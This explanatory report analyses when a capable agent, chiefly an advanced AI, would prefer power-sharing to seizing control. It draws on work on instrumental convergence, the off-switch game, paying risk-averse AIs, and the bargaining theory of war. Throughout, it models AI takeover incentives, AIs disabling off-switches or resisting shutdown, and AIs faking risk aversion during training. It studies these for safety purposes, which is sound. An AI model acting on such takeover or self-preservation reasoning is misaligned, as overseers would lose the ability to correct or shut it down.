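# When capable agents prefer checks and balances to seizing power

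## What does it mean to prefer checks and balances to seizing power?

In this report, an agent is anything that has goals and picks actions to further them, whether a person, a government or a program. An agent that is stronger than its neighbours can try for dominance, a position from which it imposes its decisions on all the others and they cannot remove it, or it can support an order in which the others keep some means of stopping it. Kings, parties and states have all faced this choice, and since about 2008 researchers have asked how an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would make it.

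An agent prefers checks and balances, in this sense, if it expects to do better under them, by its own standards, than it would by trying to take control. It doesn't need to be modest or well-meaning to have this preference.

### Balance of power, and checks and balances

People use the word "balance" for two things. In a balance-of-power order, no agent is capable enough to defeat all the others together. Checks and balances are rules and institutions that let some agents block, judge or remove others, such as courts, elections and a legislature with a veto.

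A balance of power can exist without checks, and checks can exist without a balance of power. Suppose three families in a valley each have ten armed riders. If one attacks, the other two can field twenty riders against its ten, so power is balanced. But the valley has no court or council, so a family can dam the stream unless its neighbours are willing to go to war over the water. Now suppose one family has a hundred riders, but a council of elders settles water disputes and the big family obeys when it loses. This valley has a check but no balance, since the other families' twenty riders could not enforce the council's rulings. The capability gap, meaning the difference between what the strongest agent can do and what the others can do alone or together, is a hundred riders to twenty. The hard part of the subject is explaining why the big family would keep obeying.

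The two arrangements also fail in different ways. A family can end a balance of power by buying rifles, without breaking any rule. A council can lose its authority in an afternoon, even if no family has gained more riders.

### What the agent compares

Four outcomes matter: the agent may rule alone, share power, live under someone else's rule, or cease to exist. In the extreme form of ruling alone, the agent has no significant rivals and can set policy for the whole world by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls such an agent a "singleton" in *The Superintelligent Will*.

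Not everyone ranks the four in that order. Some people would rather live quietly than rule, and some would rather die than submit. The difference between subjection and elimination can also be small. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) from change, because a future self with other goals will not pursue the present ones. On this view, an AI that survives defeat with its goals rewritten has lost most of what it was fighting for. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects that defeated systems would still accept changes that keep some of their original goals rather than be completely destroyed. How bad defeat is therefore depends on the terms the winner offers.

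An agent can compare uncertain prospects on a common scale by calculating their expected utility. It gives each outcome a number for how much it values that outcome (its utility), multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Utility is not the same as resources. Someone who already owns half the world may get little utility from the other half, which is one reason a sure share can beat a gamble. In a March 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the standard argument that agents ought to choose this way because others can exploit them if they don't. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and never end up better off. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes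 that agents maximise expected utility, but he calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical that the exploitation argument justifies it.

When several agents choose at once, the best action for each depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. In the first valley, "everyone stays home, and any two unite against an attacker" can be an equilibrium. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. For example, three families that all ruin themselves buying rifles may be in one.

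An agreement to share power is self-enforcing if the members keep to it out of their own interest, without an outside enforcer. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) wrote that a party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of what it would gain by continuing. Suppose a partner gets 10 a year from the agreement and could grab 60 today by breaking it. If the partner values each year at 90 percent of the year before, the future payments are worth 90 today, so it stays. At 80 percent, they are worth only 40, so it breaks the agreement.

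A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. Telser's book chapter on the same theory (2009) opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so is against his interest. A deal that would benefit all sides may fail because the other parties expect the ruler to follow this advice (the commitment problem). Bostrom mentions that an AI might avoid this problem, as human rulers cannot, by making it a final goal to honour its past commitments and letting others verify that it has this goal.

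### The basic comparison

Let S be the value of the agent's share under a power-sharing order, and q the chance that the others honour it. Let W be the value of victory, L the value of defeat and p the chance of winning a bid for control. Any costs of the fight count inside W and L. The agent prefers restraint when

**q × S > p × W + (1 − p) × L**

This form assumes that a broken agreement is worth nothing to the agent. If the agent still keeps something worth B when its partners betray it, the left side should also include (1 − q) × B.

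For example, suppose victory is worth 1, an equal share 0.5 and defeat 0, and the others are 90 percent likely to keep their word. Restraint is then worth 0.45, so the agent holds back as long as its chance of winning is below 45 percent. If an agent that tries to seize power and fails can survive under the winner's rule, at a value of 0.2, the attempt becomes more attractive. The threshold drops to about 31 percent, or about 34 percent if an agent that holds back and is betrayed survives on the same terms.

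Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, describes much the same comparison in words in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He criticizes people for pointing to some incentive for an AI to seek power and stopping there. He argues that we also need to ask whether the AI would prefer its best attempt, given the chance of failure and everything it would have to do along the way, to its best option that involves no attempt. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She may want the money but still not steal it, because she might also like her job, fear prison, or think theft is wrong.

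*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a full algebraic solution for one special case. An AI earns a reward r in every period while it runs, and it discounts future reward by a factor γ per period. Humans may shut it down, with probability s per period. Cooperation is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − s)). If the AI takes over, it loses C once but removes the risk of shutdown for good, so takeover is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and s = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50r and takeover 99r − C, so the AI takes over unless C is more than about 49 periods of reward. The result is very sensitive to how far the AI can trust humans not to shut it down. If s is 0.001 instead, cooperation is worth about 91r, and a loss of just over 8 periods of reward is enough to deter takeover.

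Saklakov makes the large assumption that a takeover always succeeds, which sets p to 1 and removes the defeat term. If a takeover can fail, and failure means immediate shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside needs about a 51 percent chance of success in the first case and 92 percent in the second.

Each of the following questions concerns one part of the inequality. How quickly additional resources lose value determines how far S falls below W, and concern for the distant future changes the weight of both. Bargaining, coalitions and the institutions that rulers create to constrain themselves mostly concern q, the chance that a share stays safe once someone could profit by taking it. History and experiments give evidence of how agents have chosen. Trade, law and verification could raise S and q or lower p. A large capability gap pushes p towards 1 and may weaken everyone's reason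 to honour agreements.

### Why the question arose for AI

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. More money and computing power would help it win more games, so it has reason to acquire both, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing them.

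Bostrom generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both claims are true, an AI with harmless-looking aims could still be dangerous.

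Neither argument directly implies that an agent will seek dominance. Omohundro's list of ways to get resources from others includes trade, which is peaceful, as well as manipulation, theft, domination and murder. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts with a powerful AI choosing whether to trade with humans or steal from them when no third party can enforce anything. Bostrom warned that the reasons for unlimited acquisition may not hold for agents that compete with others of similar power, and that the strategic complications were poorly understood.

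### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the stronger claim that the agent will therefore pursue power. The second claim is stronger because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the rest to one. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money and hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

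The example illustrates the logic well but is weaker evidence about powerful agents. Almost nobody has ever had a real chance at ruling the world, so ordinary people's lack of interest in it is little evidence of what they would do if p were close to 1.

Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021, which many readers took as formal support for the stronger claims. Roughly, if one state gives access to a relabelled copy of everything that another state gives access to, plus more, then most ways of assigning rewards to states favour moving to the first. The shutdown state leads only to itself, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent can count sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents now prefer to go there. So either the danger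 is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what real agents will do. Even without that objection, the theorem concerns staying switched on, which is much less than ruling over anyone.

Tarsney defends part of the thesis, measuring power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal wants to avoid the few terrible ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants a better chance at the few it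 likes.

Near-absolute power is the exception. It lets an agent bring about almost anything, so almost every agent has an incentive to seize it, unless the agent already does very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope to get close to absolute power. The case for expecting a power grab is therefore stronger when the capability gap is larger. Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and by many routes. For such an AI, the defeat term vanishes, and a slight preference for W over S is enough to favor a takeover attempt.

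Defenders of the classic view reply that the amount of power matters. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) grants that disempowering others has expected downsides, but doubts that moderate power serves an open-ended goal, one where more is always better, as well as massive power does. This seems right for agents with such goals, but it leaves open how many agents have them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". A prediction also requires the magnitudes, which are the terms of the inequality.

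### Restraint that pays and restraint valued for its own sake

Two agents can behave identically under a constitution for different reasons. One has calculated that q × S is the larger value. The other thinks it wrong to rule people without their consent, or dislikes the idea. In the formula, W, the value of victory, is low or even negative for the second agent. Saklakov models such an agent by making the cost of takeover enormous, which produces the right behaviour but doesn't explain how to build one.

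Whether an agent values restraint for its benefits or for its own sake matters when circumstances change. Bostrom imagines an AI that calculates decimals of pi and cooperates with humans because cooperation gets more decimals calculated. Once it expects more decimals from destroying humans, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". An agent that holds back for the benefits does so only while they last, and they change as it grows stronger. Restraint valued for its own sake can survive a rise in p if the value is strong enough, but it is harder for others to confirm, because an agent waiting for a chance to seize power has every reason to claim it. We also cannot assume it by default. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an inherent aversion to power is no more likely than an inherent desire for it.

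Most human order rests on a mixture of deterrence and moral values. Carlsmith's example is crime, which societies limit both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. The two trade off. An agent with a mild distaste for domination needs less deterrence than one with none, because its W is already lower.

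## When is a secure share worth more than a gamble on total control?

An agent that would probably lose a fight for control also has less reason to start one. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), the researcher Carl Shulman argued from this that the basic AI drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so. If its chance of victory falls from 90 percent to 30 percent, the danger may fall by much more than two thirds, because at 30 percent the AI may decide not to rebel at all. Shulman suggested that if people can't build reliably safe AIs, they could at least build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it gets by winning.

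How much the odds of winning total control matter to an agent depends on how it values resources. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it values each additional unit less than the one before, as most people do with money. Shulman claimed in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that agents with very different goals would be risk-averse in this way, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. A risk-averse agent would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought victory very likely.

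Anna Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman, illustrated the claim with the example of an AI that wants the universe to contain copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for that many copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 percent chance of everything. If the maximum would just fill the universe, it prefers the gamble. If the maximum is far more than the known universe could hold, the AI spends what it has on experiments, because of the tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more. Salamon expected this AI to be fairly risk-averse too, because doubling its resources wouldn't double its chance of a discovery.

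That last case is the weakest part of the argument. It requires an AI that plans around probabilities as small as 1 in 10^20, and such an AI might want total control anyway so that nobody could interrupt its experiments. The argument also doesn't establish how often training would produce the exceptions, which are goals whose satisfaction grows in proportion to resources.

People seem to be risk-averse on this scale. Salamon mentioned that the judge Richard Posner asked whether people would prefer a guaranteed happy life in the United States or a 10 percent chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10^100) years. Most people apparently choose the ordinary life.

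### What has to be true before an agent rebels

Carlsmith lists conditions an AI must meet before its incentives to rebel matter. It must make plans, act on them coherently, and include rebellion among the plans it considers. It must also care about consequences far enough ahead to have time to gain power and then use it. An AI that must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet conditions like these, because good assistants and employees meet them. He is much less sure that the incentives will favour rebellion.

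He breaks those incentives into four quantities. "Satisfaction" is how much the agent values its best option if it doesn't rebel, and "ambition" is how much it values what success would bring. "Inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, and "failure aversion" is how much it dislikes trying and failing. In the previous section's inequality, satisfaction sets S, ambition sets W and failure aversion sets L. Inhibition lowers both W and L.

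In Carlsmith's example, a would-be thief has a 50 percent chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose she rates her present life at 7 out of 10, the life of a rich fugitive at 8 and prison at 1. She would rather succeed than stay as she is, but the attempt is worth only 4.5 on average, and she would need about an 86 percent chance of success to risk it. If lying and stealing also lowered the rating of either outcome by a point, even certain success would leave her no better off than she is today.

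Her employer could therefore make theft less likely by improving the security of the payment system, making her job more pleasant, or hiring people who dislike stealing. Carlsmith calls measures that change what an agent can do "option control" and measures that change what it wants "motivation control". He thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on the extremes, either AIs that people could trust with any amount of power or defences that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Moderate amounts of both kinds of control may be enough to make restraint the better choice.

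### How large must the share be?

A simple formula shows how much risk aversion can change the price of restraint. Count total control as 1 unit of resources and defeat as 0, and let the agent's utility from a share x be x^a. If a is 1, the agent is neutral about risk. The smaller a is, the faster additional resources lose value. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth p. If the others are certain to honour the agent's share, the share is worth x^a. The agent therefore accepts when

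**x > p^(1/a)**

The smallest acceptable shares for a few values are as follows.

| Chance of winning | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the right value of a for a ruler or an AI, and real preferences may not follow a power function at all. At even odds, lowering a from 1 to 0.1 cuts the smallest share the agent would accept by a factor of about 500. At a 99 percent chance of success, the same change barely reduces it. Risk aversion therefore makes an agent willing to accept a small share only when it faces a substantial risk of losing.

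The others may also break their word. If they honour the share with probability q, and a betrayed agent ends up with nothing, the minimum share becomes (p/q)^(1/a). For p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, that is 56 percent of everything at a = 1, 31 percent at a = 0.5 and about 0.3 percent at a = 0.1. A more risk-averse agent accepts a smaller share when it trusts the promise more than its own chances. But if q is below p, the formula gives more than 100 percent for every value of a, so no share is large enough.

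### Paying an AI not to rebel

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill apply this reasoning in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse about resources and then pay them for their work. Suppose training goes wrong and produces an AI that only wants to make paperclips. Today it would have little to lose by rebelling, since people would modify it or shut it down as soon as it began making them. If it earned money it could spend on paperclips, it would risk losing that income by rebelling.

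The utility function they recommend is

**u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)**

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects later, and α sets how quickly more money loses its value. Utility rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it. With α = 0.01, the first $100 brings the AI to 0.63 and $1,000 brings it to 0.99995, so the rest of the universe can add almost nothing.

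In the main example, the AI gives rebellion a 50 percent chance of success. Success would bring it an enormous fortune, with a utility of almost exactly 1, and failure would leave it with nothing, so rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI cooperates, the humans promise it x dollars, but it sees only a 51 percent chance that they will pay. Cooperation then has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which rises above 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, this sum is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want 98 percent of the universe to cooperate.

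In general, the minimum payment is ln(q / (q − p)) / α. If the AI's trust in the humans (q) rises from 51 to 90 percent, the payment falls to about $81. If q is only a tenth of a percentage point above the AI's chance of victory (p), the payment is still about $620. If q falls to p, no payment is enough, as before. Thornley and MacAskill state a similar condition, that the AI must think payment for cooperating is more likely than success in rebelling. An AI that is almost certain to win will usually fail this condition, and they don't claim that payment would restrain it.

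Unlike the power function x^a, this function has an upper limit, so $394 is enough however much the AI could win. An agent with the power function wants some fraction of everything, and even a tenth of a percent of the universe is an astronomical amount. Thornley and MacAskill regard the limit as essential, because without it some prize would always be large enough to tempt the AI, even at terrible odds. The function also keeps the AI's attitude to a given bet the same at every level of wealth. A person with a million dollars will accept bets that would frighten someone with a hundred, but this AI wouldn't become bolder as its wages accumulated.

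Developers wouldn't need to hit an exact value of α. At α = 0.000001, an AI is nearly risk-neutral for bets of about a thousand dollars, yet it would still give up an even chance of ruling the universe for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Developers may be able to afford that if the AI's work is worth far more.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. The AI would never risk a coup, but it would constantly steal small amounts. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. At α = 0.01, it cooperates. At α = 0.1, it steals, because $10 already gives it 63 percent of all the utility it could ever have.

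A risk-averse AI might also accept payment to weaken its own position. If a piece of safety research would reduce an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe to do the research properly, while the AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99.

Thornley and MacAskill see no obvious argument that would talk a clever AI out of preferring a 51 percent chance of $394 to an even chance of the universe, foolish as that preference looks. Because the AI maximises expected utility, nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it where it started but with less money. Many risk-averse people would accept a bet if they could make it a thousand times, because the wins and losses would average out. But if an AI with this utility function dislikes each of a set of independent bets, it also dislikes the whole set.

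### Objections to the proposal

Readers of the forum LessWrong challenged Thornley in the comments on *Risk Averse AIs*, a summary of the proposal. One argued that a cautious AI might take the money, or do nothing, until takeover became easy, and that a reckless AI could even be better for humanity because it might attempt takeover early, fail, and leave people with alarming evidence.

Thornley replied that an AI will only try to take over early if it sees some real chance of success, perhaps more than 1 percent, and that this is a large risk to run for evidence. An attempt that went far enough to convince the public would also be more likely to succeed. Paying an AI is a safer way to learn what it wants. A tester could give it some money, tell it to donate the money to a charity, and promise that nothing will happen if it disobeys. If the AI buys paperclips instead, it has revealed its goals.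 The critic still expected people to take a failed takeover much more seriously than the results of a laboratory deal, but on balance would prefer AIs to be risk-averse if developers could choose.

The objection about delay is correct but incomplete. Under the formula, an AI that keeps getting stronger will rebel once p passes q, so payment secures cooperation only for a period that depends on how fast p rises. Thornley and MacAskill want developers to use that period to get help with aligning stronger systems, and the proposal is worth little if they don't.

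Another commenter worried that outsiders could manipulate an AI that sells its loyalty for $394 by buying it themselves. The bounded utility function helps prevent this. If the AI thinks its developer is 51 percent likely to pay and an outsider is at most 50 percent likely to, it will stay with the developer even if the outsider offers the whole universe. The outsider's message might also be a test. However, this protection lasts only while the developer is more credible than the outsider. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers and users to make many fake offers to AIs, which would reduce the AIs' trust in real ones. They discuss remedies ranging from company honesty policies to property rights for AIs.

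The same commenter doubted that such a cautious AI could be useful, because an AI that helps run a company worth trillions must take risks. Thornley answered that the caution would apply only to the AI's own money. Hedge fund traders are mostly risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers design bonuses that get them to take risks with the fund's money.

Training is the hardest part because nobody can safely give an AI real opportunities to take over the world and reward it for declining them. Developers would have to train on small bets and hope that the same attitude carried over to large ones. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000, which is still far less than what an AI could gain by taking over the world. An AI that already had ambitious long-term goals might also fake risk aversion until training ended. One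 commenter pointed out that a scheming AI could become so cautious that it never accepted a deal either.

Thornley argues that risk aversion is an easier training target than most, though he doesn't claim to be confident that the training would work. Developers can calculate which of two bets the utility function favours, so they can reward the right answer every time, whereas they often can't tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. They also don't need to get the function exactly right, as long as the AI prefers a modest payment it expects to receive over a less likely victory. In an earlier experiment he cites, researchers needed only 32 examples to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. In his own group's small experiments, on models with about 8 billion parameters, caution learned at low stakes carried over to high stakes well but far from perfectly.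 These results are encouraging, but no experiment can offer a model total control, and a model's answers about imaginary prizes are least informative when it has a strong reason to deceive its trainers.

### When taking control is the safe option

In all these examples rebellion is the gamble, but in Saklakov's model cooperation is the gamble, because takeover is certain to succeed and an AI that cooperates risks being shut down. However small that risk is in each period, shutdown comes eventually. A patient enough AI will therefore fight almost regardless of what it loses in the conflict.

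Saklakov's AI adds up its discounted rewards, so it is neutral about risk. A risk-averse AI would give up more to take over. In the earlier example with a 1 percent risk of shutdown, the risk-neutral AI would give up at most about 49 periods of reward. If it instead values its total discounted reward by the square root (a = 0.5), the limit rises to about 54 periods, and at a = 0.1 it rises to about 60. An AI that cooperates might be shut down and lose everything in the first few periods, and a risk-averse one will give up more reward to rule that out. Whether risk aversion favours restraint therefore depends on which option the agent sees as riskier.

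Impatience makes takeover less attractive. In Saklakov's model, an AI that seizes power gives up its reward for the period in which it acts, even if it loses nothing else. At a shutdown risk of 1 percent, this loss alone deters an AI with a discount factor below about 0.91. An AI with a factor of 0.9 that faces a 10 percent risk will sacrifice up to 3.7 periods of reward for its safety. Salamon considered the extreme case of an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape. She noted that the designer has to tell such an AI how to measure time, and the AI could then tamper with the clock.

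Saklakov also considers how humans would respond. If they know that the AI would lose nothing by taking over, they shut it down first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to wait. On this account, peace is stable only if the AI would do worse by fighting and the humans know this. This is hard to satisfy, since Saklakov also argues that working out a complex AI's incentives exactly may take more computation than anyone could manage.

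A risk-averse agent might also want control to prevent disasters. Thornley and MacAskill take this worry seriously, because their AI would give up almost any gain to avoid a small chance of something terrible. They respond with an example in which an AI wants blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which someone makes 2,000 red ones. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, so a rebellion with even odds of success cuts the chance to 10 percent. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20 percent, but in 51 percent of cases it will have earned $394 and made 394 blue paperclips. With α = 0.01, those paperclips remove about 98 percent of the harm. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8 percent chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2 percent chance of a much milder one, which the AI slightly prefers to a 10 percent chance of the full catastrophe.

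The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a dollar being as useful after the catastrophe as before it, and after many disasters it isn't. If an AI's main fear is that people will erase its goals, $394 won't make up for that once it happens. An agent that can protect what it cares about only by being in charge will not accept a small payment instead.

### Goals that leave room for others

Some agents want only a limited amount. The genome collector who can fit every copy into a trillionth of the universe gains nothing from the rest, so its share is worth as much to it as total control. If defeat and betrayal are equally bad, only the two probabilities matter, and it holds back as long as q is greater than p. Such an agent is very easy to satisfy but not necessarily safe, because it will take over if it comes to think that doing so would protect its trillionth more reliably than trusting its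 neighbours.

Other agents are unsure what they ought to want. Saklakov cites the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a rational AI disables its off switch unless uncertainty or some other incentive makes it better to leave the switch alone. For example, a machine might have a plan that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −0.8 by the standards it is trying to serve. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.1. If it leaves the switch alone and people turn it off only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.5. The machine still does better by leaving the switch alone as long as people misjudge the plan less than about 44 percent of the time.

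The benefit disappears as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 95 percent sure its plan is good, going ahead is worth 0.91, while leaving the switch to people who make mistakes 10 percent of the time is worth 0.85. Uncertainty can also make power more attractive, because an agent that doesn't yet know what it wants may try to keep every option open. It has a reason to accept checks only if it thinks people can help it learn what it wants, and that they couldn't help as much after it took control.

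An agent may also care that others have a say. Suppose that, leaving this concern aside, it values an equal share at 0.5, defeat at 0 and victory at 1. It would then hold back only if its chance of winning was below 50 percent. If ruling over unwilling people lowers the value of victory by 0.4, that threshold rises to about 83 percent. If it lowers the value by more than 0.5, the agent prefers its share even when it is certain to win.

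Carlsmith warns that an AI's inhibitions about particular methods restrain it less when it has many ways to take over, because it can probably find one that it doesn't mind. An agent that hates violence, for example, might take control by fraud or persuasion. But if the agent objects to the outcome, a world in which nobody else can refuse it, that objection applies to every method.

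## Why do rivals settle instead of fighting, and what stops them?

An agent with no objection to ruling others may still choose not to seize power, because fighting uses up resources and its rivals will give up something to avoid it. The agent and its rivals then bargain over how much it gets, and either side can fight if the talks fail. Political scientists have studied this kind of bargaining for decades to understand wars.

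Much of that work builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which starts from the fact that war is always wasteful. Two states that reach a settlement by fighting would both have done better to agree on it beforehand. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides didn't find a deal that both preferred to fighting. It isn't enough to say that one side expected to gain, or that no world government existed to prevent the war.

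### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.8, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A war is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B. Both prefer any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9. This set of splits is the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, A's share in the range runs from

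**p − c_A to p + c_B**

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their two costs of war added together, however uneven the odds of winning. Their relative strength determines where the range lies, so a peaceful settlement can be very unequal. Fearon measures the costs relative to the stakes, so they are high for two states with little to gain from each other, even if a war would do little damage.

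The result assumes that the prize is divisible, that there is a true probability of victory, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, so two risk-averse rivals would have deals to choose from even if fighting wasted nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked gambling enough to violate the third assumption, with Hitler as a possible exception.

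### Bluffing

Rivals can fail to settle if they don't know which deals the other side would accept. Suppose A knows the odds of winning a war but not how costly B would find one. B's cost is either 0.02 or 0.2, and A thinks the two equally likely. A can safely demand 0.82, or it can demand the whole prize, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.2. Demanding the whole prize gets A all of it half the time and a war worth 0.7 the other half, an average of 0.85. A therefore demands the whole prize and accepts an even chance of war. Fearon proved that under broad conditions a state in A's position will run some risk of this kind, as long as its own costs are not too large.

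A learns nothing if B merely announces that it is willing to fight, because B wants A to demand less and would make the announcement whether or not it was true. A signal is believable only if a less determined B would not want to send it. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but it also makes war more likely.

In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Germany's secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better information about both armies but couldn't use it to change Russian minds, because the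 Russians wouldn't have believed a boast, and proof of how Japan meant to win would have helped them prepare.

These cases fit the theory, but Fearon acknowledges that he knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's stubbornness that the rival was stronger than they had thought. This should sometimes happen if private information about military strength often matters. The political scientist Robert Powell adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bluffing explains long wars poorly, because fighters learn a great deal about each other in the first few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

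### Deals that nobody can trust

Two rivals who know everything about each other can still fight if one of them will later have reason to break any deal they make. A power shift, meaning a change over time in each side's chance of winning, can give one of them that reason.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, compete over two periods, each with a prize worth 1. Victory is permanent, so a side that wins in the first period gets both prizes. If they fight, each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.1. B makes the offers. A's chance of winning a fight is 0.7 in the first period but will fall to 0.2 in the second.

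If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, B can give A at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow A could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so B will offer only 0.1 then. A attacks because peace is worth at most 1.1 to it, less than the 1.3 it expects from attacking.

War leaves B with 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both would do better if A received 0.7 of each prize, which would give A 1.4 and B 0.6. B would promise this today. But tomorrow B could get 0.7 by fighting and only 0.3 by keeping the promise, so A doesn't believe it.

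Fearon argues that a declining state may attack a rival it doesn't expect to attack it later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival has grown stronger. Some German leaders had this fear about Russia in 1914. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a promise that it wouldn't. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk war.

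Raising A's losses from fighting may not prevent war. If they double to 0.2, attacking is worth 1.2 to A, but peace is worth only 1 because B no longer needs to offer A anything tomorrow. A prefers peace only if its losses exceed 0.4.

Reducing the shift works better. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B would have to offer it 0.3 tomorrow, and peace would match the 1.3 that A expects from attacking. B would end up with 0.7, compared with 0.5 from a war. A rising agent can therefore gain by limiting its own growth, even if it cares only about its share. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. When one state gained territory, it sometimes let others make matching gains to give them less reason to attack.

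Powell found a general condition for such wars. Fighting is certain if, between one round of bargaining and the next, the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than the total value peace would save. A change large enough to cause a war if it happens in one round can therefore leave room for a deal if it is spread over many.

First-strike advantages similarly reduce the room for a deal. In the single-prize example, suppose A wins with probability 0.85 if it strikes first and 0.75 if B does. A needs at least 0.75 of the prize to hold back, and B will concede at most 0.85, so the range of acceptable deals is half what it was. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, only one acceptable deal remains. Continuing to talk also shifts power, because it gives the rival a chance to strike first. The shadow of the future can't sustain such a deal, because a rival that has been destroyed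 can't punish the attacker.

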